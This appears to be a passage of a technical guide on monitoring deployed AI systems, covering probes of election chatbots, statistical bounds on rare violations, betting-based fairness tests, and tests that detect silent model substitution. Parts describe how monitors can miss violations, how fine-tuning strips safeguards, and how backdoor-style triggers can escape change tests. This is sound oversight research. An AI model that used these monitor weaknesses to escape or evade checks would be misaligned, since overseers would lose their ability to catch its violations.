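A probe can estimate how often a system responds in a particular way in a given situation, but only if the test conversations resemble the real ones. Estimating how often the situation arises requires records of use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which requests for whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations with its Claude chatbot. Even if Claude had answered every such request with a list of candidates, it would have done so in only about one in 10,000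 US conversations.

OpenAI objected that NPR's test did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to treat the result as a rate, but it does not address a stricter standard. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that any rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". One list is enough to contradict a claim that a chatbot never recommends candidates. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disputed what the rule means, replying that Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts. A written policy should specify before the test whether such a list counts as a recommendation.

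### Does the probe reach the system that customers use?

In the nonprofit's October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had done part of the work through an *API*, an interface that lets software call a model directly. The nonprofit said it had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

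Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. A website chatbot consists of a model and whatever the provider has added, such as default instructions, web search and filters, and an API call may reach only the model. Anthropic also said it had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice. A probe sent through the API could miss such a change.

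Research on other topics supports the same conclusion. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states its main finding in its title, and cites earlier work in which identical prompts got different responses from bare model calls than from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the chatbots personalise their answers.

The nonprofit's comparison is the right kind of evidence, but "comparable" is hard to assess without the number of questions and disagreements. The researchers could get a clearer answer from a matched-pair test, sending each question through both interfaces on the same day and counting the questions that Claude answered correctly through only one. Until someone publishes such counts, the one-in-three figure is weaker evidence about Claude's website than about the model behind it.

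Outsiders may have no programmatic access. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how they can instead type the questions by hand, or build a copy of the chatbot by extracting its standing instructions and giving them to a publicly available model. It describes Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot, as a good candidate for copying because its underlying model is publicly known. A copy is easy to question, but a violation by the copy only suggests that the original may do the same until someone reproduces it there.

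The same choice arises for the lender's monitor. Test applications sent straight to the scoring model would skip the software that applies the cut-off. They would also skip the step that produces the refusal reasons, where Earnest's alleged problem with those reasons arose.

Two testers using the right interface can still get different answers to the same prompt. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations among the causes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that providers make many updates without announcing them, so a model can change while its name stays the same. The record of each probe should therefore include the date, interface, account type, location, language and settings.

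### Side effects, cost and permission

Probing a live system can have real consequences. A test booking takes a seat off sale, and a test loan application may trigger a request for a credit file. An airline can limit the damage by starting with searches, which change nothing, and by booking refundable fares on flights with many empty seats. It could also test a separate copy with a dummy payment service, but it would have to show that the copy behaves like the live system.

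Test records can also distort the passive checks. Suppose the lender approved 500 well-qualified test applications labelled as group B, and these stayed in its three-month records. Group B's approval rate would rise from 42% to 48% and the ratio from 0.70 to 0.81, so the lender would appear to meet the four-fifths threshold. The monitor has to mark its test records and exclude them, as auditors do with dummy entities in accounting systems. The scoring software must not be able to read the mark, because it might then treat tests differently.

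Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge that audit studies waste other people's time and usually proceed without their consent. They argue that only an important question justifies this. As a warning, they cite a Columbia business-school professor who, in 2001, sent restaurants letters falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued him and the university.

Sending probes often takes less work than checking the answers. The nonprofit collected almost 1,800 answers a day, but its accuracy figures for voting questions come from a sample. Training an auditor also takes computing power and data. Mishra and colleagues used two data-centre graphics processors for each training run, and their method needs a large number of practice conversations. Holding these with a live booking system would be unwise.

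A provider can authorise tests of its own system, although it may also need the agreement of partners such as the card processor. Outsiders face more obstacles. Many websites' terms of service forbid automated access, and in 2014 one of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That advice is dated because the Supreme Court read the act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but a provider can still close testers' accounts. Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourced audits partly because a paid human tester is less likely than a program to break such rules. Submitting invented loan applications is also risky because false statements to a lender can be a crime. An outside auditor of the lender would therefore want written permission that names the test accounts, limits the number of applications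 and makes someone responsible for removing them.

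## How much evidence supports a conclusion

The lender's approval-rate ratio of 0.70 is exact for the three months because the monitor counted every decision. Statistical methods are necessary when the monitor has read only some of the cases, when the checker makes mistakes, or when the conclusion is about how the system tends to behave, including how it will behave next month. The same methods apply to logged cases and probes.

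### Zero violations in 3,000 cases

Suppose a reviewer reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations with the booking assistant, judges every one correctly and finds no unconfirmed charge. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

If a reviewer checks a random sample of 3,000 conversations and finds no wrongful charges, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrongful charges is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a sample this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. For n clean cases, the bound is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A single wrongful charge in the sample would raise the bound to 0.16%. At 3,000 conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean three wrongful charges a day. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the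 reviewer would need about 30,000 clean conversations.

The usual textbook margin of error is useless when no events have been observed, because it gives 0% plus or minus 0%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 warning by Hanley and Lippman-Hand that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

A bound based on probes covers only conversations like the probes. Whether it is based on probes or logs, a bound covers only the violations the reviewer was looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead bounds the chance that the next conversation contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. A classical estimate of this chance divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of conversations. If four kinds of failure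 have each appeared once in 3,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is roughly 4 in 3,000.

### Why flagged cases are not a random sample

Reading 3,000 conversations takes 100 hours at two minutes each, so an airline will want a checker to do most of the reading. A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of violations it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of compliant cases it does not flag. For example, an airline might have 90,000 conversations in a month, a true violation rate of 0.1%, and a checker with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

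| | Violation | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 899 | 971 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 89,011 | 89,029 |
| Total | 90 | 89,910 | 90,000 |

The checker flags about 1.08% of the conversations, and about 7% of those flags are actual violations. Neither figure is close to the violation rate. False alarms outnumber real violations because compliant conversations are far more common than violations. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations will also never see the 18 violations the checker missed, and if it started missing more, the only change they would notice is fewer flags.

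*MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021) examines a related policy, in which software asks experts to label cases only when it detects an anomaly in the inputs. The paper proves that this policy has no useful worst-case guarantee with any anomaly detector, because a model's accuracy can collapse with no visible change in its inputs. The paper's own program requests more labels when the inputs look odd, but also requests some at least once every set period.

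*Stratified sampling* uses the flags without assuming they are accurate. The monitor divides the cases into groups, or *strata*, samples each at random, and weights the results by stratum size. Suppose reviewers read all 971 flagged conversations and confirm 72 violations, then read a random 3,000 of the others and find none. By the rule of three, the unflagged stratum contains at most about 89 violations, so the month's total is between 72 and 161 with 95% confidence. A simple random sample of the same size, 3,971 conversations, would contain about four violations and give an upper bound of about 207 for the month.

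A checker that gives scores allows more strata. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method called ABae, which groups records by a lightweight model's score and has a more compute-intensive model label a sample from each group. The lowest-scoring group needs a sample too, because it can contain matches. In *SignalCount*'s data, a lightweight classifier gave 1.37 million record-and-criterion pairs scores so low that the system treats them as non-matches, but the production verdict was "yes" for 0.42% of them, or about 5,800 matches.

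### Correcting for the checker's errors

A monitor that knows its checker's error rates can work backwards from the flags. Write r for the true violation rate, f for the share of cases flagged, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from violations that the checker catches and from compliant cases that it gets wrong:

f = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives the corrected rate:

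r = (f + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

With the airline's figures, the formula gives (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.79, or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges.

In practice the airline has to estimate specificity from cases that people have labelled. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 compliant conversations. The estimated specificity is 99.0%, with a 95% interval from about 98.2% to 99.5%. At 98.2%, false alarms alone would produce more flags than the airline saw, and the formula returns a negative violation rate. At 99.5%, it returns 0.75%. So even with 1,000 carefully labelled conversations, the airline can only narrow the violation rate to between zero and seven times its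 true value.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of cases the checker has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of compliant and violating cases that people have labelled. When r is 0.1%, the specificity term has a weight of almost 1 and the sensitivity term a weight of one in a million, so nearly all the labelling effort should go into compliant cases. Even with unlimited scored conversations, the airline would need about 244,000 labelled compliant ones to estimate the rate to within 0.05 percentage points. Reviewers could reach the same precision without the checker by reading about 15,000 randomly chosen conversations.

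For rare violations, then, the formula is a poor substitute for having people confirm the flags, as in the stratified design. The formula works much better for common violations. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity marks 30% of answers correct, and about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

A corrected rate of zero is also weak evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's specificity as 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, so the paper's correction formula gives a rate of zero whenever the judge flags fewer than 3.2% of cases.

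Low sensitivity causes the opposite error. Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent passed all its automated checks, although people found defects. They calculate that if a checker catches a fifth of defects and reports a 10% defect rate, the true rate could be 29% to 56%, which they call an order-of-magnitude illustration. They conclude that when a checker reports no defects and nobody has measured its sensitivity, human labels are needed to put an upper bound on the true rate.

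A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges that marked exam answers from two models. On biology questions, the same judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a comparison that favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An airline that replaces its assistant's model therefore needs new labels to measure the judge's error rates again.

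Error rates may not carry over between policies either. The classifier's probabilities in *SignalCount* are very accurate on average across many criteria, but the system's counts are about 15% too high in aggregate because the errors for a single criterion don't cancel out.

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids some of these problems. It averages the checker's verdicts over all cases, then adds the average difference (human minus checker) in a random sample that humans have labelled. The result is valid however inaccurate the checker is, but an inaccurate checker makes the interval wide. Fiedler found that a refined version was much more stable than the 1978 formula, provided that the labelled cases came from the model under evaluation.

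### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate assumes a single test on a sample whose size was fixed in advance, but a monitor tests again whenever new data arrive. If a fair lender runs a separate 5% test on each month's decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing all the accumulated data each time raises the rate less, but ten evenly spaced tests still bring it to about 19%. If the monitor tests after every decision with no end date, a false alarm is certain eventually, as *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out.

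The lender could divide its 5% false-alarm rate among a fixed number of looks, but it would have to choose the schedule beforehand. An *anytime-valid test* keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often people look at the data or why they stop.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, brought such a test to fairness monitoring. It works like a game. An imaginary sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each pair of decisions, that the lender favours group A. Each pair consists of one applicant from group A and one from group B. With Y = 1 for an approval and Y = 0 for a refusal, each pair multiplies the sceptic's wealth by:

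1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B)

The sceptic must choose the stake λ, a number between −1 and 1, before seeing the pair. A negative stake is a bet on group B. The running product is called the *wealth process*. Here is the start of an invented run with λ fixed at 0.4.

| Pair | Group A applicant | Group B applicant | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved | refused | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | approved | approved | 1.0 | 1.40 |
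| 3 | refused | approved | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 4 | approved | refused | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 5 | refused | refused | 1.0 | 1.18 |
| 6 | approved | refused | 1.4 | 1.65 |

The sceptic raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. At the lender's approval rates of 60% and 42%, the wealth grows by about 3% per pair and typically reaches 20 after about 100 pairs, so six pairs are far too few.

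If the lender approves both groups at the same rate, the factor averages 1 whatever the stake, so the sceptic's expected wealth stays at 1. If the sceptic stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, it can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the expected wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1. This guarantee is a case of *Ville's inequality*. It doesn't depend on a schedule, so the monitor can look after every pair, stop early, or carry on after a disappointing month.

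The bet above tests for equal approval rates, which is stricter than the lender's policy. To test the four-fifths threshold, the lender can change the factor to 1 + λ(0.8 × Y_A − Y_B), with λ between 0 and 1. The factor averages at most 1 as long as group B's approval rate is at least four-fifths of group A's. With a well-chosen λ, the wealth takes about 670 pairs to reach 20. Group B submits about 44 applications a day, so the alarm would come after roughly two weeks, compared with two or three days for the stricter test.

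Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake automatically from past results. They prove that the expected number of pairs grows roughly as 1/(Δ − ε)², where Δ is the real gap between the groups and ε is the gap the policy tolerates. Halving the excess over the tolerance therefore takes about four times as much data.

Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit-default, US census and health-insurance data, using models that treated the groups unequally. (They report a gap of about 1.1 for the census model, which is impossible for a difference between two rates.) They also ran a standard permutation test on successive batches of data. Its false-alarm rate was far above the intended level without a correction for repeated testing, and the corrected version needed more data than betting did. Betting kept to the intended rate and was almost always the fastest test at any given false-alarm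 rate. They did not compare it with other sequential tests, so the results mainly show the disadvantages of using fixed-sample tests for continuous monitoring.

### Tests for tolerances, many groups and adaptive probes

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to test whether a deployed model's risk stays below a limit as the data change. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) tests many streams of data at once. A simple way to do this is to average the wealths of the separate bets. With ten groups, detecting a violation against just one would then require that group's wealth to reach about 200, which at 3% growth takes about 75 more pairs.

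An auditor may also want a test that can conclude that a system complies. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit of a credit-approval system that stops when the evidence for compliance or violation is strong enough, or when the auditor runs out of queries. Audits of models near the legal tolerance were often inconclusive. Access to the model's scores sometimes reduced the number of queries, but a gap in average scores is only a proxy for a gap in decisions. The stopping thresholds are also practical choices without an exact guarantee, so testing by betting is a better choice for a lender that needs a provable false-alarm rate.

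Adaptive probing is harder to handle because the auditor picks each test after seeing the last result. Zhou and colleagues show that a test based on betting can do this. They set a minimum accuracy and test the claim that the system reaches it in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases. The auditor may bet against any such subgroup at any time. In one experiment, they audited a language-model pipeline that extracts social information from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and in some experiments it reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

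Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. In simulations where the system had a real weakness, auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often missed it and passed the system. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies general robustness only when the auditor is sure to eventually find any weakness that exists. They also prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up a budget of cases chosen in advance.

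### Monitors that report an interval after every decision

Another family of monitors estimates how unequal the lender's approval rates are, rather than only raising an alarm. These monitors report an interval for the approval rate, or for the gap between groups, and update it after each decision. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built such monitors for a simulated bank, and each update took less than a millisecond.

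Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees. A *pointwise sound* monitor has, say, a 95% chance of being right at any one moment, but if it runs forever it will almost surely be wrong at some point. A *uniformly sound* monitor has a 95% chance of being right at every moment of the whole run. For an unchanging approval rate, after t decisions, the margins are:

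pointwise: √( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2t )

uniform: √( 1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t ÷ √6) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ t )

Here δ is the error probability, set to 0.05. After group B's 4,000 applications, its approval rate would be 42% plus or minus 2.1 points pointwise, or 4.8 points uniformly. Combined with group A's margins, these give a ratio between 0.65 and 0.76 pointwise, and between 0.58 and 0.84 uniformly. The uniform interval still includes 0.80 after 10,000 applications, whereas the bet aimed at the four-fifths threshold would usually have raised an alarm within 700 pairs. A lender that wants to detect a specific violation quickly should therefore run the bet, and use the intervals to estimate the gap.

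*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) made this sort of monitoring easier to set up. It extends the RTLola language with operators for probabilities, so that demographic parity can be written in one line. It plots the results live and marks each moment when a gap exceeds its threshold. The researchers used it on the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025, which Google has to report to an EU database. The store moderated over 90% of reported Italian and English content automatically throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends.

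FairMon compares observed shares with a threshold and does not calculate a margin of error. Suppose a lender approves half the applicants in each of two groups over the long run, and FairMon checks the four-fifths ratio in weeks with 50 applicants per group. Chance alone would push the ratio below 0.80 in roughly a quarter of those weeks. FairMon can pull early estimates towards an expected value, which reduces these false alarms but doesn't guarantee a maximum rate. It is therefore best to follow up an alarm with a formal statistical test.

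### Decisions that depend on one another

The simple formulas treat each case as a separate piece of evidence. If a faulty update causes 40 unconfirmed charges in one afternoon, the airline has seen one fault and learned little about how often faults occur. Likewise, sending one script to the assistant 3,000 times mainly shows how consistently it handles that script.

Cano and colleagues illustrate the danger with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10%. Someone tosses one coin for a very long stretch before switching to the other. Half the tosses are heads in the long run, but a monitor that assumes a single unchanging coin would report a bias with high confidence.

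Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, allow for such dependence, but they need a known upper bound on the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before the starting point stops affecting the process. They also assume that the process has already settled into its long-run pattern. By the formula that Cano and colleagues give for this monitor, allowing for dependence multiplies the number of decisions needed to estimate a simple rate within the same margin by 9 times the mixing time. If the mixing time were 10 decisions, the lender would need 90 times as much data and would have to justify the figure of 10.

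Resampling whole clusters is a more practical approach for sampled logs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared pairs of comments from reviews of 82 scientific papers, and calculated its intervals by resampling papers instead of pairs. The airline could resample customers or days in the same way.

### Changing populations

If the applicants or the model change, the lender no longer has a single approval rate to estimate. The betting test still works if it is changed slightly to test whether the two groups' rates are equal at every moment. When Chugg and colleagues switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, their test stayed within its false-alarm limit, while the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its limit. However, a gap that lasts only a week may close before it triggers an alarm. After an alarm, the lender also needs other tests to find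 out whether the model or the applicants changed.

Predictions need stronger assumptions. Cano and colleagues prove that no monitor can estimate a long-run rate if there is no limit on how the system may change. For example, a lender that has refused everyone so far might approve everyone from tomorrow. Ginart and colleagues reach the same conclusion about labelling, and their guarantees assume a limit on how far the data can shift from one step to the next. A sudden model update would break that assumption.

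### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Checking a lending model against a policy about prediction errors requires repayment data, which a lender has only for the loans it makes. Cano and colleagues note that textbook examples assume the lender learns every applicant's outcome. Early outcomes are also misleading because they overrepresent defaults. A borrower can default on a five-year loan in the third month, but cannot finish repaying it by then.

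The refused applicants are a bigger problem, because the lender can't observe whether they would have repaid. Suppose 1,600 of group B's 1,680 approved borrowers eventually repay. The lender also refused 2,320 applicants from the group, so it approved somewhere between 41% of the group's good borrowers, if all the refused applicants would have repaid, and 100%, if none would have. Ten times as many records with the same proportions would leave that range unchanged. The lender could narrow it by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses.

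### Small groups

Suppose a third group sends only 60 applications in three months and the lender approves 25 of them. The approval rate is again 42%, but the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 54%. The ratio to group A's 60% could therefore be from 0.50 to 0.90. At 60 applications a quarter, the paired bet on the four-fifths threshold would take nearly three years.

Checking a rule about error rates leaves even less data on small groups, because the check uses only some of each group's members. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits of equal opportunity, which compare approval rates only among people who would repay, needed considerably more data than audits of overall approval rates.

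Waiting for more applications or combining several quarters helps only if the lender's behaviour stays the same. Merging the group with a larger one gives a narrower interval, but that interval is for the combined group's approval rate, and merging could hide a violation in the smaller group. Matched probes are often better for a small group because the monitor can write as many test applications as it likes, although they test a different rule. Until enough real applications arrive, the claim about the group's approval rate stays undecidable.

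## Detecting that the deployed model has changed

A test result applies to the version of the system tested. Suppose the airline's assistant passed its payment tests in March, and the supplier of its language model replaced the model in April. The March result is then evidence about a system customers no longer use, and the airline may not know about the change. Its software calls the model over the internet by name, and the supplier can replace the model, compress it to save money, or edit its instructions without changing the name.

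In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model's name stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had tested it the week before could not tell whether the results still held.

Detecting a change is easier for a lender that runs its own scoring model, because it can compare a hash of the model file with the hash recorded at approval. If the lender buys scores from a vendor whose software always gives the same application the same score, it can resubmit the same 100 test applications every night, and a single different score would reveal a change. Detecting a change in a language model requires statistical tests because its answers vary even when nothing has changed.

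### Version labels and signed statements

Some suppliers offer dated model names, which customers tend to treat as fixed versions. One of OpenAI's older interfaces also returns a *system fingerprint* with each answer, which is a code for the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one prompt to six OpenAI model names with all settings fixed, and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Even the most stable name, a GPT-4o version dated May 2024, returned 37 codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of its answers. OpenAI does not document exactly what the fingerprint covers, so a new code may indicate a different server rather than a different model. Either way, a customer cannot use the fingerprint to confirm that the tested version is still running.

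The supplier could show whether the model has changed by running it in a trusted execution environment and signing each answer together with a statement of the weights and settings that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend this for high-stakes regulatory decisions, but it needs costly infrastructure and the supplier's cooperation. Without these signed statements, customers have to infer changes from the model's answers.

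### Same model, same behaviour, same compliance

Two systems run the same model if their weights (learned parameters) are identical. They behave the same if, for every input, they give each possible response with the same probability. They have the same compliance status if both comply with the policy or both violate it.

A model's behaviour can change even when the model itself has not. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them. At the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). A changed model can also behave much like the original. Suppliers often *quantise* a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it costs less to run. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues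 (2025) could not reliably distinguish the 8-bit versions of two models from the originals.

A change in behaviour may not affect compliance. The assistant might start greeting customers more warmly but still wait for them to press "Confirm and pay". Compliance can also change even if behaviour stays the same, for example when a new mix of applicants pushes the lender's approval-rate ratio below 0.80.

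A system can stop complying even if its model stays the same, because an edit to the assistant's instructions can remove the confirmation rule without changing the weights. A new model may still obey every rule the old one obeyed.

### Comparing two sets of answers

The basic method is to send the same probes at two different times and test whether the answers differ more than chance would explain. Suppose that at approval the airline asks the assistant 200 times for a flight to Oslo on Friday. The assistant searches immediately in 120 conversations and first asks for the departure airport in 80. A month later, in another 200 conversations, it searches immediately in 96 and asks for the airport first in 104.

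To check whether chance could explain the difference, the monitor pools the 400 results, splits them at random into two groups of 200, and repeats this thousands of times. About 2% of the splits produce a gap at least as large as the observed 12 percentage points. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore report a change. An airline that repeats the test every night would need an anytime-valid version.

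Free text is harder to compare because almost every answer is unique. The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues turns each answer into a number. It requires a trusted copy of the claimed model, called the *reference*, and works as follows:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the supplier's model, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the reference.
3. Score every answer. At each position, rank all possible next words by the probability that the reference gives them, and average the logarithms of the ranks of the words in the answer.
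4. For each prompt, calculate the share of reference answers that score below the supplier's answer.

If the two models are the same, the 100 shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten in each tenth of the range. Thirty shares in the top tenth would suggest that the supplier's model often produces words that the reference model rarely would.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of genuine and substitute answers, ranging from 0% to 100% substitute, and averaged the detection rates. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three models, and 86% to 90% for hidden instructions designed to disable a model's safeguards. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it was 4.9%, which is about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce if the model had not changed.

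The choice of probe matters too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model. On a probe with highly varied answers, 42% of the compressed model's answers gave it away. On a more predictable probe only 6% did, barely above the false-positive level of about 5%. If a supplier sends a share ε of requests to the compressed model, and a share q of its answers give it away, the number of probes needed is:

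m = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. With ε = 10%, q = 42% and δ = 5%, the monitor needs about 72 probes.

### Why honest suppliers can differ from the reference

Two honest suppliers can run identical weights with different settings. The *temperature* controls how often a model picks less likely words, penalties discourage it from repeating itself, and default instructions can change its tone. Each combination produces its own distribution of answers. The *null hypothesis*, the statement that the test tries to reject, is therefore a set of distributions:

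P is one of the distributions P_c, where c is any permitted configuration

The test's threshold has to be high enough to limit false alarms even for the permitted configuration that produces the most of them. Raising the threshold makes real substitutions harder to detect.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, reduce this problem by using a difference in how the changes affect a batch of answers. A new setting shifts all the answers together, while a supplier who secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model adds a few odd answers to an otherwise normal batch. Their test has four steps:

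1. Score how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, relative to what that model would normally write, in standard deviations.
2. Find the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch balance around zero.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold based on honest answers from 16 to 19 permitted configurations.

The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary services that appeared to be honest. The researchers then built batches of 200 answers in which about a tenth came from a substitute model. The test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and request type they tried. The answers for one audit cost less than 16 cents. When Mei and colleagues compared the two methods on 10% substitutions, with the same permitted configurations, the rank-based test detected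 none of them.

The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. On long answers, one deployment of that release escaped detection at least 93% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the batch. This is a serious weakness for compliance monitoring, because switching to a neighbouring release is an ordinary way to replace an approved version.

Which configurations to permit is partly a policy question. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the permitted set, the model developer's own service failed 27% of the short-answer audits. Another service, which openly adds its own instructions, failed 79% of the short-answer audits and 99% of the long-answer ones. Whether these failures are false alarms depends on what the customer approved. An airline that approved one exact set of instructions would want the alarm, so its approval should list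 the settings the supplier may change.

### Tool choices as the signal

Some services return only a tool call when the model uses a tool, which leaves no text to compare. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the choice of tool instead. Its method gives a model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, asks it to schedule a meeting, and records which one it calls. Models differ consistently in these preferences. The method runs 20 such tasks 50 times each and applies a shuffling test like the one above.

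With these 1,000 queries per model, AgentProv, the rank-based test and an older text comparison called MET each distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. AgentProv made fewer errors when the researchers kept the weights of five models fixed and added each of three instructions, one of which was a single space. It wrongly reported a different model in one of the 15 cases, compared with eight for the rank-based test and ten for MET.

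Wang and colleagues count all of these as false positives because the weights had not changed. For the airline, that is only partly right, because its confirmation rule may be part of the instructions, and a test that is insensitive to new instructions could miss the edit that removes the rule. AgentProv is better suited to checking whether the supplier has swapped the model than to checking whether the whole assistant is still the one the airline approved.

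AgentProv is also less sensitive to partial substitution. It found no significant difference when GPT-4o-mini answered half the requests meant for GPT-4o. However, it can use a developer's official service as the reference when checking a reseller, whereas API-TAIL needs the model's weights.

### Testing for a shift in one behaviour

An airline may care less about which model is running than about whether a particular behaviour has changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score each answer for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and compare the scores of the old and new models. They use testing by betting and allow a tolerance ε for small shifts. Each prompt multiplies the sceptic's wealth by:

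(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) ÷ e^ε

Here b and b′ are the scores of the old and new answers, and φ is a small neural network trained on earlier answers to tell the two models apart. Dividing by e^ε cancels any gain from a difference within the tolerance.

Researchers used further training to remove the safeguards from three models. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when both sets of answers came from the same model.

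A version of Llama 3 trained on the ordinary tasks of describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences became more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less. A supplier's update can therefore affect compliance with rules unrelated to its stated purpose, so the airline should not rely on release notes to decide which rules to retest.

The airline could replace the toxicity score with a check for charges made before confirmation. But the test compares the new assistant with the old one, not with the policy, so an assistant that had always broken the rule would pass. An improvement can also cause an alarm. When Richter and colleagues switched to a model that translated better, the test usually reported a change after only 100 samples. They acknowledge that the test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a secret phrase that triggers bad behaviour.

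### How much answers vary when nothing has changed

Change tests need to allow for a service's ordinary variation, which can be large. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, planned to use language models to judge partial solutions to arithmetic problems, but the judges failed reliability requirements set in advance. In the first study, the judge's repeated rankings of four solutions had a median correlation of 0.40, below the required 0.90. In the second, the researchers sent 100 identical requests again at least a day later, and only 78 produced the same ranking of ten candidates, below the required 99.

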